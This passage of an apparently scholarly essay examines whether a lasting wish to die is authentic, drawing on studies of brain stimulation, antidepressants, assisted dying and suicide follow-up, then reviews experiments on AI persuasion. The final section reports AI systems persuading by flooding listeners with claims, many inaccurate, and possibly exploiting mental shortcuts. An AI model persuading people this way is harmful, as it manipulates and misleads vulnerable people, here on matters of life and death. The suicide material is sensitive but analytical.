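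Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six Australian patients and five of their caregivers for *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*. Surgeons had implanted electrodes that continuously stimulated part of each patient's brain. One man worried beforehand that he might come out "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values. At least nine months after stimulation began, he said he was definitely back to being the man he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver largely agreed but found him a little more self-centered.

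Other participants gave less clear-cut accounts. A woman who compared her depressed self to a devil and her treated self to an angel said she would like to keep "this personality", which sounds more like choosing a self than recovering one. Another patient told her caregiver that she had at times acted out of character, and the caregiver linked some of those times to changes in the stimulation that had led to manic episodes. Another caregiver could no longer remember what the real patient was like. The patients had lived with a diagnosis of depression for an average of 18 years, so some hardly had a recent healthy self to compare with.

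*Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* reports that stimulation doesn't usually change patients' sense of identity, and that any changes are usually mild and temporary. *Losing Meaning* notes that some patients whose personality has changed insist that it hasn't, or say that they are their old selves again, while their families disagree. Philosophers have written about these questions far more often than researchers have asked patients about them. Of 77 works in the review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews or similar works, and only ten were interview studies.

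In *‘In my life antidepressants have been…’*, Gibson, Cartwright and Read (2016) asked New Zealanders to complete that phrase. Of 1,747 people who had taken the drugs, 54 percent gave a positive account, 16 percent a negative one and 28 percent a mixed one. Some believed the drugs had saved their lives. Others felt calmer but less like themselves, and one said that stopping was like waking up and being in touch with herself again. A respondent who normally thought of herself as considerate said she had been the complete opposite on the drugs.

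People who have stopped often report something similar. In *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, eight of the 31 people interviewed had come off the drugs, and they valued feeling more like themselves. People who felt most like themselves on the drugs had less reason to stop, so these eight interviews don't show how common the experience is. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a review, reports that roughly 40 to 60 percent or more of users in various studies say their emotions are dulled, but also that people with this complaint may be more likely to answer surveys.

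Lifting a person's mood does not always reveal her own wish or always replace it. A person whose treatment restores her interest in her friends has a good claim to have recovered something, but one who becomes indifferent to them does not, even if she suffers less. Feeling like oneself is weak evidence on its own, because a treatment that changes mood may change that feeling too.

Treatment can produce an adaptive preference. One respondent in Gibson and colleagues' survey believed that antidepressants had kept them in an unhealthy relationship by making unacceptable behavior tolerable. Lifting the woman's mood might similarly reconcile her to a life she had been right to find empty. But it is just as possible that her life is full of things she would care about if she weren't too low to notice them.

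### Altering a brain and altering its surroundings

Many people would be more suspicious of a wish to live that came from a drug than of one that came from a happy summer with friends. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the means make no moral difference in themselves. He calls this principle ethical parity and argues for it in two versions in his book *Neuroethics* (2007). In the stronger version, quoted on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the mind extends into the things people think with, such as notebooks, so altering those things is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering the brain. In the weaker version, which doesn't assume an extended mind, a change to a person's surroundings is as objectionable as a change to the brain, to the extent that the same reasons count against both.

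*Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the stronger version of the principle, which depends on a disputed theory of the mind, and keeps a heavily modified form of the weaker one. The woman's case depends only on the weaker version. If a drug would be wrong because it dulled her judgment, then arranging for her to be exhausted would be wrong for the same reason.

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object to some ways of changing a person's mind. They want the law to recognize a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from severe interference with one's mind by the state or other people. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, list some of Bublitz and Merkel's examples, including a restaurant that spikes drinks with a substance to increase appetite and an implanted electrode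 that covertly changes brain activity.

Their defense depends on the difference between direct and indirect interventions. In Bublitz's chapter *Why Means Matter*, indirect interventions are stimuli that people perceive through their senses, such as an argument or a film, and direct ones are biological or physiological. Bublitz and Merkel argue that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so she has less control over the states they produce, and those states reflect less of who she is. A woman who hears an argument for living can compare it with her other beliefs, which she can't do with a drug as it enters her bloodstream.

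Levy (2016), in a *St Cross Seminar* talk, replied that an influence a person processes psychologically may destroy just as much control as a direct intervention, and that a direct intervention may be harmless. He added that indirect influences at present threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction between direct and indirect doesn't work even as a rule of thumb. A superpersuader is a strong example for Levy, because without acting directly on the woman's brain, it might still leave her with less control over the outcome than she would have over the effects of a pill.

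Douglas and Forsberg describe two cases that seem to support Bublitz and Merkel, though they don't think the cases settle the matter. In one, a barista thinks a regular customer looks unhappy and secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant in his coffee. In the other, a barista thinks her customer seems wheezy and secretly gives him an asthma drug. Both baristas interfere with a customer's body without consent, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in an additional way, and a duty not to interfere with minds would explain why. Douglas and Forsberg point out, however, that we can object to a state altering its citizens' minds without supposing that people have a special right against this, because the practice would usually do more harm than good.

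In a later book, *Protecting Minds*, Douglas draws the line differently, arguing for a right against some influences that change a person's mental states by processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Secretly drugging someone is the most obvious violation, but subliminal images and the conditioning built into some computer games can also violate the right. This explains the barista case without relying on whether an influence enters through the eyes or the blood. Some critics think familiar wrongs already cover such cases, or that such a right would forbid too much ordinary influence. Sean Aas is among those who have replied to them.

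All these writers are mainly concerned with what one person may do to another. If the woman asks for the drug, nobody has violated her right, and on Levy's view the wish to live that follows is just as much hers even though a chemical started it. Leon Kass, whom Ahlin Marceta quotes, would object that people who improve themselves by practice or study can see how their efforts changed them, whereas a drug changes people without their taking part. A happy summer also gives the woman friends and plans, which are reasons to be glad. A drug doesn't give her these directly, but it may enable her to find them.

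### Boredom and the very long life

Bernard Williams wrote about a woman much like her in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), which takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos has been 42 for 300 years because she drank an elixir of life. Nothing gives her joy any more, and she refuses to drink the elixir again.

Williams's explanation relies on a distinction between desires that are conditional on being alive and categorical desires, which are not. Someone who expects to be alive tomorrow wants to be free of toothache then, but this conditional desire gives her no reason to be alive. A categorical desire, such as a wish to finish a novel or see a child grow up, can give her a reason to go on living because it does not depend on the assumption that she will be alive. Pomona College's *Williams on immortality Notes for December 1* adds that we can satisfy some desires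 either by getting what we want or by getting rid of the desire, but we can satisfy a categorical desire only by achieving its aim. A pill that cures a craving for cigarettes may serve a smoker as well as a cigarette would, but a pill that stopped a composer from caring about her unfinished symphony would not give her what she wanted.

A wish for relief differs from a wish for an ending in the same way. If the woman wants her life to have an ending, as a story does, removing that wish doesn't satisfy it.

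Williams set two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person who lives it must be the same person who wants it now, and her future state must be suitably related to her present aims in wanting to survive. He thought these conditions led to a dilemma. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen and make sense to someone of that character will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to prevent boredom, the later life may have so little to do with her present aims that she has no reason to hope for it.

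Williams was also suspicious of a direct cure for boredom, because boredom can be a response to something real, and a person who isn't bored may have stopped noticing it. Removing an immortal person's awareness of other interests and possibilities could make them content at every moment. He would want to know whether treatment had given the woman new things to live for or had only stopped her from minding that she had none.

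John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that one can, but people return to music, good food, sex and prayer for a lifetime without tiring of them, provided they leave some time in between. A varied enough mixture of these might last forever. Fischer also pointed out that people's characters already change a great deal within a normal life. A child of ten can look forward to being grown up, even though she will care about very different things. He saw no reason why a longer life should be any different, if the change comes about in the right way.

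Fischer's reply makes boredom look less inevitable, but it doesn't show that the 300-year-old woman is mistaken about her own, because repeatable pleasures don't help someone who has stopped enjoying them. The reply does suggest a distinction between treatments. One that restored her enjoyment of music, which she had loved for 250 years, would fit Williams's conditions fairly well, while one that gave her a sudden passion for a hobby she had always despised would fit them badly, however happy it made her.

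Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) raises the same problem for a whole species. Humans meet aliens who find human suffering intolerable and propose to alter humans so they no longer feel pain. In one ending the alteration goes ahead, and some people choose to die rather than undergo it. Those who remain would presumably not want to go back. The change replaces the values by which people judge it, so neither the humans before it nor those after it are neutral. It isn't obvious whether the earlier judgment should prevail because it came first, or the later one because it comes from people who have lived the new life.

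### A month of lifted mood

Suppose the woman accepts a treatment that lifts her mood for a month and then wears off. In the second week she wants to live, and she calls old friends and plans a trip. On day 31 her mood drops again, and she wants to die as much as before.

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who stayed manic as long as his brain stimulator was on. His doctors judged him incompetent in that state. With the stimulator off he was severely disabled but could decide for himself, and he chose to have it on. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not, but she had no testimony from him to confirm this.

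The doctors could rule out one of his two states because he was incompetent in it. The woman has capacity in both of hers, so which wish is her own depends on the theory. The table applies each theory to her case.

| Theory | State that decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whichever she is in, unless she disowns its wish | She approves of each wish while she has it |
| Christman | Neither by itself | She should be able to accept the wish and its history in more than one frame of mind |
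| Mele | Either | She arranged the treatment, it wore off, and nobody implanted her wish to die |
| Adaptive preferences | The untreated state, if she can have the treatment again | She would be choosing death with a happier life still open to her |
| Low mood hides the self | The treated state | Only then can she see past her mood |
| Treatment makes a new self | The untreated state | The woman who wanted to live existed only because of the treatment |
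| Levy | Whichever leaves her better able to understand and weigh her situation | How the state came about doesn't matter in itself |
| Bublitz and Merkel | Probably the untreated state | A directly produced state reflects her less, and she agreed to only a month of it |
| Williams | The untreated state, unless the month revived aims she recognizes as hers | Contentment alone gives her no reason to go on |

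What she says on day 31 can break some of these ties. If she wants to die but wishes she could want to live again, Frankfurt's test supports more treatment, because her higher-order desire is to want to live. If she says the month was pleasant but she was glad to have her own mind back, the test supports her wish to die. The result of the adaptive-preference test depends on what she has been offered. If the treatment was a single trial that nobody will repeat, she may have decided that she doesn't want a happier life because she can't have one.

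Having known both states doesn't settle which wish is her own. On day 31 she remembers the good month, but during that month she also remembered the ten bad years. A low mood can make happy memories seem distant or false, and a high one can do the same to unhappy memories. People who treat the lifted state as the real one have to explain why raising a mood would reveal a person's true wish but lowering it wouldn't. If a drug made a contented woman want to die for a month, hardly anyone would conclude that it had revealed her true wish. Those who favor the lifted state could answer that low mood narrows what people notice more than good mood does, but that is a claim about how well she judges in each state, and it would need evidence about her.

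She could make the comparison fairer by writing to herself before the month ends. If she writes only that she feels wonderful, she will learn little from the letter on day 31. But she might write that she wants to see whether her great-granddaughter finishes the bridge she is building. That is a categorical desire, and she can consider it in either mood. If she still cares about the bridge when she is low, the treatment has uncovered a desire she already had, and she has a reason to live that doesn't depend on taking the drug. If she understands the letter but doesn't care about the bridge, there is much less reason to say that the month revealed her real wish.

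## How often wishes to die change, and what changes them

How often wishes to die fade, and why, should partly determine how long an AI waits before honoring one and what it offers in the meantime. Researchers have followed dying patients, psychiatric patients and people who survived a suicide attempt. Many stopped wanting to die, or at least stopped asking to. Others went on wanting it, sometimes after good care. Most of the studies show how often these changes happen but not why.

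### Dying patients

The psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues interviewed 200 terminally ill inpatients for *Desire for death in the terminally ill* (1995). Almost half sometimes wished that death would come soon, but only 17 had a serious and pervasive desire to die. Of these, 59 percent had a depressive syndrome, compared with 8 percent of the other patients. The researchers managed to interview six patients again after two weeks, and the desire had weakened in four. They wrote of the "inherent transience" of many such wishes, but a follow-up of six patients is weak evidence for that.

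An earlier study of 44 patients, *Is it normal for terminally ill patients to desire death?* (1986), found clinical depression in all ten who had wanted an early death. But the researchers acknowledged that they lacked criteria for depression that didn't depend on suicidal thoughts. If a wish to die counts toward the diagnosis, as in Feinberg's Catch-22, the diagnosis can't do much to explain the wish.

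Chochinov's group later measured the will to live repeatedly in patients with terminal cancer. According to the summary *Will to live in the terminally ill*, it fluctuated substantially. Anxiety and depression predicted it at first, but breathlessness became the stronger predictor as death came closer.

Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000), in *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide*, had much larger numbers. Their interviewers visited 988 Americans whose doctors expected them to die within six months. About one in ten had seriously considered euthanasia or a doctor's help to die. Two to six months later the interviewers returned to those who were still alive, and 620 people answered the question both times:

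| At the first interview | Considering it at the second | Not considering it at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 71 had considered it | 35 | 36 |
| 549 had not | 29 | 520 |

Months later, half of the patients who had considered an assisted death no longer did, and almost as many others had started to. The overall share only fell from 11.5 to 10.3 percent, so two opinion polls would have shown almost none of these individual changes. But patients' first answers did help predict their later ones, since 49 percent of those who had considered an assisted death were still considering it, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't.

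Patients who began to consider an assisted death between the interviews were much more likely than others to have depressive symptoms, and somewhat more likely to be short of breath. Worsening pain made no detectable difference. How other people treated the patients may also have mattered. At the first interview, 22 percent of those who felt unappreciated had considered an assisted death, compared with 8 percent of those who felt appreciated.

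Emanuel and colleagues concluded that doctors should not take such requests as settled, and that a waiting period is an important safeguard. Their data support that advice for dying patients, though considering an assisted death is much weaker than wanting one, and 289 patients died before the second interview. Some of the changes may also have occurred simply because researchers asked a hard question twice. In *Stability of Attitudes Regarding Physician-Assisted Suicide* (1999), up to a third of participants changed their view of whether assisted dying was ethical, a question about other people's deaths as much as their own.

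Counting requests for euthanasia can mislead even more than counting how many patients consider it. Guirimand, Dubois and colleagues (2014), in *Death wishes and explicit requests for euthanasia in a palliative care hospital*, searched two years of staff notes on 2,157 patients in Paris. They found 195 patients who had voiced a wish to die and 61 who had asked for euthanasia, which French law prohibited. Only six of the 61 asked again. The other 55 may not have changed their minds. The typical patient's last request came a week before the end of their stay, and most stays ended in death. Patients also have little reason to repeat a request that the hospital can't grant.

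All six who repeated their request had symptoms that the staff were struggling to control. They stopped asking, or didn't, for very different reasons:

- One woman's sadness eased during two months of intensive care and antidepressants, and she moved from asking for euthanasia to saying only that she wished to die.
- Two patients stopped asking as drugs and weakness made them less conscious, which nobody should count as a change of mind.
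- A man on a ventilator asked for continuous sedation instead.
- A former dancer of 84, who could not bear what illness had done to his body, showed the staff photographs of himself in his stage costumes and kept asking until he died.
- A woman originally from Belgium stopped asking once she learned that she could transfer there for euthanasia. Her symptoms disappeared and she never raised the subject again.

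### When doctors treat the cause

*Depression, Hopelessness, and Desire for Hastened Death in Terminally Ill Patients* (Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2000) found that 17 percent of cancer patients in a palliative hospital had a strong desire for a hastened death. Depression and hopelessness each helped to predict that desire independently of the other. The obvious next experiment is to treat the depression and see whether the wish to die changes.

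The same group, Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010), then offered antidepressants to depressed patients with advanced AIDS in *Impact of Treatment for Depression on Desire for Hastened Death*. The desire for death fell sharply in patients whose depression lifted and changed little in those whose depression didn't. Time alone doesn't explain the difference well, because the same weeks had passed for everyone. But recovery wasn't randomly assigned, and those who responded may have had more visitors or milder disease. The two scores will also tend to fall together because a questionnaire about wanting to die overlaps with one about depression.

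Recovery from depression does not reliably reverse the choices a person made while depressed. In *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, Ganzini, Lee and colleagues asked older psychiatric inpatients which life-sustaining treatments they would want, on admission and again at discharge. Of the 43 who completed the study, 24 were in remission by discharge. Most of those 24 wanted no more treatment than before. The ones who did want more had been more severely depressed and more hopeless at the start. Refusing life-sustaining treatment is different from wanting to die, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every bleak preference is a symptom of depression.

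O'Mahony, Goulet and colleagues noted in *Desire for hastened death, cancer pain and depression* that patients with cancer pain commonly report a desire for death. They also noted that there was little evidence that easing the pain reduced this desire.

Oregon has allowed doctors to help terminally ill residents die since 1997, so researchers there can study people who have made a real request. The psychiatrist Linda Ganzini and her colleagues surveyed the state's doctors about the first 143 or so patients who asked. She later recounted in the National Academies' *Experiences with and Reflections on Physician-Assisted Death in the United States* that about one request in six led to a prescription. In almost half the cases, the doctor did something substantial for the patient, such as treating pain or making a referral to a hospice or a mental health professional. The original paper, *Physicians'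 Experiences with the Oregon Death with Dignity Act* (2000), reports that 46 percent of patients who got such help changed their minds, compared with 15 percent of those who did not.

This large difference is the best evidence that ordinary care can change a considered request, but it probably overstates the effect. Doctors decided whom to help and would naturally do more for patients whose problems they knew how to treat. They also described their own patients from memory. A doctor who arranges a hospice place may show the patient that he hopes she will drop the request, so some of the change could be due to his disapproval. Slightly more than half of the patients who got substantial help did not change their minds.

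Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008) interviewed 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for help to die or had contacted an advocacy organization (*Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians’ aid in dying*). Fifteen were depressed. By the end of the study, 18 had received a prescription, including three who had been depressed when interviewed. All three used theirs within two months.

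One of the three, an elderly woman with cancer, had said that depression somewhat influenced her request. She was the only depressed participant to accept the researchers' offer to help arrange counseling. After she was treated, a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had lifted, but she still went ahead. Her case shows that a wish to die can outlast a depression that contributed to it, though not how often this happens.

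Among participants who had died by the end of the study, the 18 who had received a prescription had wanted to die less than those who had not. They had rated their desire to die at 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.7 for the others. Half of the 18 never used the prescription and died of their illness. MDedge's *Need for Control Drives Assisted Suicide Requests* reports that Oregon patients who went through with an assisted death wanted to be self-reliant until the end. If a person wants control, treating her mood may not change her request.

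### Psychiatric requests for euthanasia

Belgium and the Netherlands allow euthanasia for suffering caused by a psychiatric illness, under strict conditions. These patients resemble the 300-year-old woman more than cancer patients do, in that they may have decades left to live.

*Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients suffering from psychiatric disorders* (Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues, 2015) reports what happened to people who asked for euthanasia between 2007 and 2011. Doctors accepted 48 of the 100 requests and carried out 35. Another 38 patients withdrew before a decision. Eight approved patients postponed or canceled because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Six of the 100 died by suicide.

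At the end of 2012, 57 of the patients were alive, and 48 of those had put their requests on hold and were managing with regular, occasional or no therapy. This is encouraging, but patients may renew a request they have put on hold, and follow-up lasted only about a year for the most recent patients. The figures also contain little information about how good the survivors' lives were.

*Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People With Psychiatric Disorders* (Schweren et al., 2025) examined nearly 400 applications from people under 24. Applicants withdrew almost half of them, and doctors rejected almost as many. About 3 percent ended in an assisted death, and in slightly more, the applicant died by suicide during the process. In a review covering older adults, Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen also report that many psychiatric patients who begin the process are ambivalent and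 that a substantial proportion withdraw.

An applicant may withdraw her request because she has recovered, or because she is tired of a long procedure that she expects to end in refusal, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean that she no longer wants to die. Some applicants killed themselves after being refused or while their requests were still under review, which shows that they had not changed their minds.

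### After a suicide attempt

The strongest reason to intervene in an acute crisis comes from follow-up studies of people who survived an attempt. In *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002), Owens, Horrocks and House combined 90 studies of people who had received medical attention after harming themselves. Within a year, typically about 16 percent had harmed themselves again and about 2 percent had died by suicide. In studies that lasted more than nine years, around 7 percent had died by suicide. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide and found that about 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes.

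Seven percent is far above the rate in the general population, so these people needed continuing help. But the great majority did not later die by suicide, which would be very surprising if most attempts expressed a fixed decision. The studies mostly recorded deaths and further attempts rather than wishes to die. Someone may survive for 20 years and still often want to die, and some people in the 2002 review had never meant to die.

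### Wishes that last

Most people who have ever wanted to die don't want to at any given moment. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen cite a study of 1,794 Dutch people aged 58 to 98, in which 18.7 percent had wished to die at some time but only 2.2 percent had wished to in the past week, so nearly nine in ten of those who had ever had the wish did not have it that week. The study could not include people who had already died because of such a wish.

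In a survey that was part of the Dutch PERSPECTIEF study, Hartog and colleagues found 267 people with a persistent wish to die. Of these, 49 had wanted to die for about a year, 168 for several years and 50 for more or less their whole lives.

Those durations come from a single survey, which can't show whether such wishes fade. Suppose 49 people in a group this size develop a lasting wish every year. If none of them ever lost it, it would take about three and a half years to reach 168 people. So if "several years" means three or four, hardly anyone's wish is fading. If it means ten, about two thirds of the wishes have disappeared. Researchers would have to go back to the same people to find out which is true, and Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen found few studies of older adults that had done so.

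A persistent wish to die usually comes and goes. Elzinga, Zomers and colleagues (2022) used the same survey to study how steady these wishes were in *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness*. Among people with a lifelong wish to die, 72 percent said that their wish to live was stronger in some periods and their wish to die in others, and the share was the same among the rest. The wish to die was always stronger for 14 percent of people with a lifelong wish and 18 percent of the rest, a total of 47 people.

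People with a lifelong wish to die more often reported trauma, while those whose wish began later more often reported bereavement. Elzinga and colleagues found that both groups most often said they needed access to a means of ending their lives, followed by acknowledgment of their feelings. Of those whose wish was not lifelong, 42 percent had never discussed it with anyone, so nobody had tried to relieve it or talk them out of it.

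Whether these wishes count as occurring without mental illness depends on where researchers set the threshold for illness. In an interview study that Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen describe, only three of 31 older people with a wish to die had a history of recurrent depression. But Hartog and colleagues excluded only people whose scores suggested severe depression, and the typical score among the 267 participants fell in the range for mild depression. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen suggest that many people who call their lives completed may have undiagnosed psychiatric disorders, but they maintain that loneliness and loss of meaning can lead to a wish to die without such a disorder.

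A wish to die may also become harder to change over time. Belar, Arantzamendi and colleagues (2024), in *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, interviewed 14 Spanish patients with advanced disease. For some, the wish disappeared when things improved and returned when the pain did. For others, it had lasted so long that it had become part of how they approached each day, and the researchers thought it could then rarely be changed. That is plausible, but they interviewed people at one point in their illness, so they didn't observe any wish becoming harder to change.

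### Relief, time or pressure

A person may stop wanting to die because somebody relieved what was causing the wish, because the wish passed with time, or because other people pressed her to give it up. If relief is responsible, the wish should ease in people whose trouble eases and return if the trouble does. If time is responsible, it should fade about equally in people who get help and people who don't. If pressure is responsible, what a person says should depend on who is listening.

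Pressure from other people can push someone toward death or away from it. Hicks (2006), in *Physician-assisted suicide*, describes a sick, elderly Dutch man whose wife no longer wanted to care for him and gave him a choice between a nursing home and euthanasia. He chose euthanasia because he was afraid of being left with strangers. His doctor knew about the pressure and went ahead. In another case Hicks collected, a 72-year-old man with severe lung disease asked his doctor to put him out of his misery. The doctor refused and promised to keep trying to help. The man took his hand and said, "Thank God. I thought everyone had given up on me."

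The second man seems to have been asking whether he still mattered, and the doctor answered that question. An AI that treated every request to die this way would misread people who meant what they said. Hicks notes that nobody has studied how common coercion is in requests for assisted dying. These studies also didn't measure how many patients gave up a wish to die because their families or doctors disapproved of it.

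| Study | What it compares | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues | The same patients about four months apart | Nothing reliably; it counts changes in both directions |
| Breitbart and colleagues on treating depression | Patients whose depression lifted and patients whose depression didn't | Relief from time, fairly well |
| Ganzini's survey of Oregon doctors | Patients who got substantial help and patients who didn't | Relief from time, in part, but not relief from a doctor's disapproval |
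| Guirimand and colleagues | Successive notes on the same patient | All three, but only in single cases |
| Thienpont and colleagues | Outcomes of 100 requests | Little, except where patients gave their own reasons |
| Elzinga and colleagues | People's accounts of their own wishes at one time | Nothing; there was no follow-up |

A better study would randomly assign people with long-standing wishes to die, who were in no immediate danger, to get help either now or six months later. Someone with no stake in the result would interview both groups in private. If the wishes faded only in the first group, time would not explain the change. Pressure would also be an unlikely explanation if people gave the interviewer the same answers they gave their families.

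Some of the patients fit none of the three explanations well. The woman in Paris and the eight Belgians with approved requests became able to go on once they knew they could stop, though nobody had cured them or argued with them. Perhaps the Belgians who postponed were just the most ambivalent and would have gone on living without approval too. But if the assurance itself helped, refusing a wish outright may prolong it in some of the people the refusal is meant to protect.

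### How far this applies at 300

We can infer very little about the 300-year-old woman from the most quoted finding, that half of dying patients change their minds within months. Those patients' circumstances were changing from week to week, while she has no breathlessness or approaching death to make her wish come and go. Her wish has also lasted ten years, long past the point when quickly fading wishes are gone, so short studies of newly expressed wishes hardly cover wishes like hers.

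The older people with persistent wishes are a closer match, but still not a close one. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen cite a Dutch study in which a doctor assessed 62 people who currently wished to die or had a weakened will to live. Only six had neither a classifiable medical condition nor an accumulation of health problems from aging. We can't learn from six people how a healthy person's wish to die changes over a decade, let alone a century.

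The causes that a cure for aging would leave in place carry over best. A healthy woman of 300 can be lonely or bereaved, feel that nobody values her, or have a low mood that falls short of a diagnosis. Each of these is associated with wishes to die in people now, and care may relieve some of them. An AI trying to judge whether her wish would last should ask about them first. It should also ask more than once, in different months, because most people with a persistent wish would give different answers at different times. If she turned out to be one of those whose wish to die is always stronger than their wish to live, that would be better evidence of a lasting wish than the ten years are.

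The earlier calculation favored waiting a year unless her chance of changing her mind was below roughly one in 500. No study has estimated that chance for someone like her, but nothing in the research suggests it is that low, so waiting the first year looks well justified. The research doesn't show when to stop waiting, because no one has followed people with wishes like hers long enough to see when those wishes stop changing.

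## How well AI persuades and treats people now

In text conversations, current AI systems persuade people better than champion debaters do, but they are nowhere near able to convince almost anyone of almost any view. Therapy chatbots have eased symptoms of depression and anxiety in some trials. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can change a settled wish to die.

### Arguing against champions

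Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

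| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

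Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some people might have changed their answer anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48 percent. A superpersuader would have to win over nearly everyone. If each conversation won over 48 percent of the people still opposed, five would win over about 96 percent. That is probably an overestimate, since the people who held out the first time would be harder to persuade.

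In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. So the AI could change behavior as well as questionnaire answers, though giving up part of £1 is a very small decision.

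### Winning on quantity

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters, who could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterward but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers then made it wait about a minute and a half and write roughly as much as a debater, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

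The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the slower AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. The AI seems to persuade better mainly because it can say more, since the average number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AIs.

It is hard to say whether this counts as rational persuasion, because listeners have so little time to assess the reasons. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways so many claims might persuade, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. In either case, the AI is doing what a very well-read friend would do. But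 people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The AI would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is manipulation on some accounts.

The study's findings on accuracy make the charitable reading harder to accept. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. How often a persuader's claims were wrong had almost no connection with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners can't tell which reasons are true, they aren't assessing them very well. This applies to human persuaders too, since those who made more claims also tended to persuade more people.

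The 300-year-old woman could protect herself better than these participants could, because she has a year instead of 15 minutes. She could ask for three claims at a time and check each one, which would remove the AI's speed advantage. However, a slowed AI still did as well as coached champions.

### What happens to accuracy

In an earlier study by the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

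Telling models to use information made them less accurate. Checkers rated 62 percent of claims from one version of GPT-4o as accurate when it had been told to use information, and 78 percent when it had been given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features they tested would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across the study.

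The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may just make more errors when they make many claims. If so, an AI might be almost as persuasive if it checked its facts. But a company that trained an AI only on whether people stayed alive would have no particular reason to make it check.

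Giving models people's initial views, and in some cases their age, politics and other details, made the models less than half a point more persuasive on average. This suggests that little of current systems' persuasiveness comes from finding each person's weaknesses. The finding doesn't show how much more persuasive a superpersuader would become by talking to the woman for decades, since it would learn far more about her than these models were told about their listeners.

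### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Researchers in the 2026 study questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people made a new decision about donating four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

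How much this rate of decay matters depends on the case. Someone in an acute crisis may need help only until the worst has passed, so an effect that lasted a weekend could save their life. If the effect on the woman faded within a year, the AI would have to keep renewing it for centuries. If her wish to die kept returning between conversations, that would be some evidence that the AI had been suppressing it without addressing its cause.

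An AI that made someone want to die could do permanent harm even if the effect lasted only one evening. Present systems may therefore be too weak to talk someone out of a settled wish to die but still strong enough to endanger someone who is wavering.

### Therapy by chatbot

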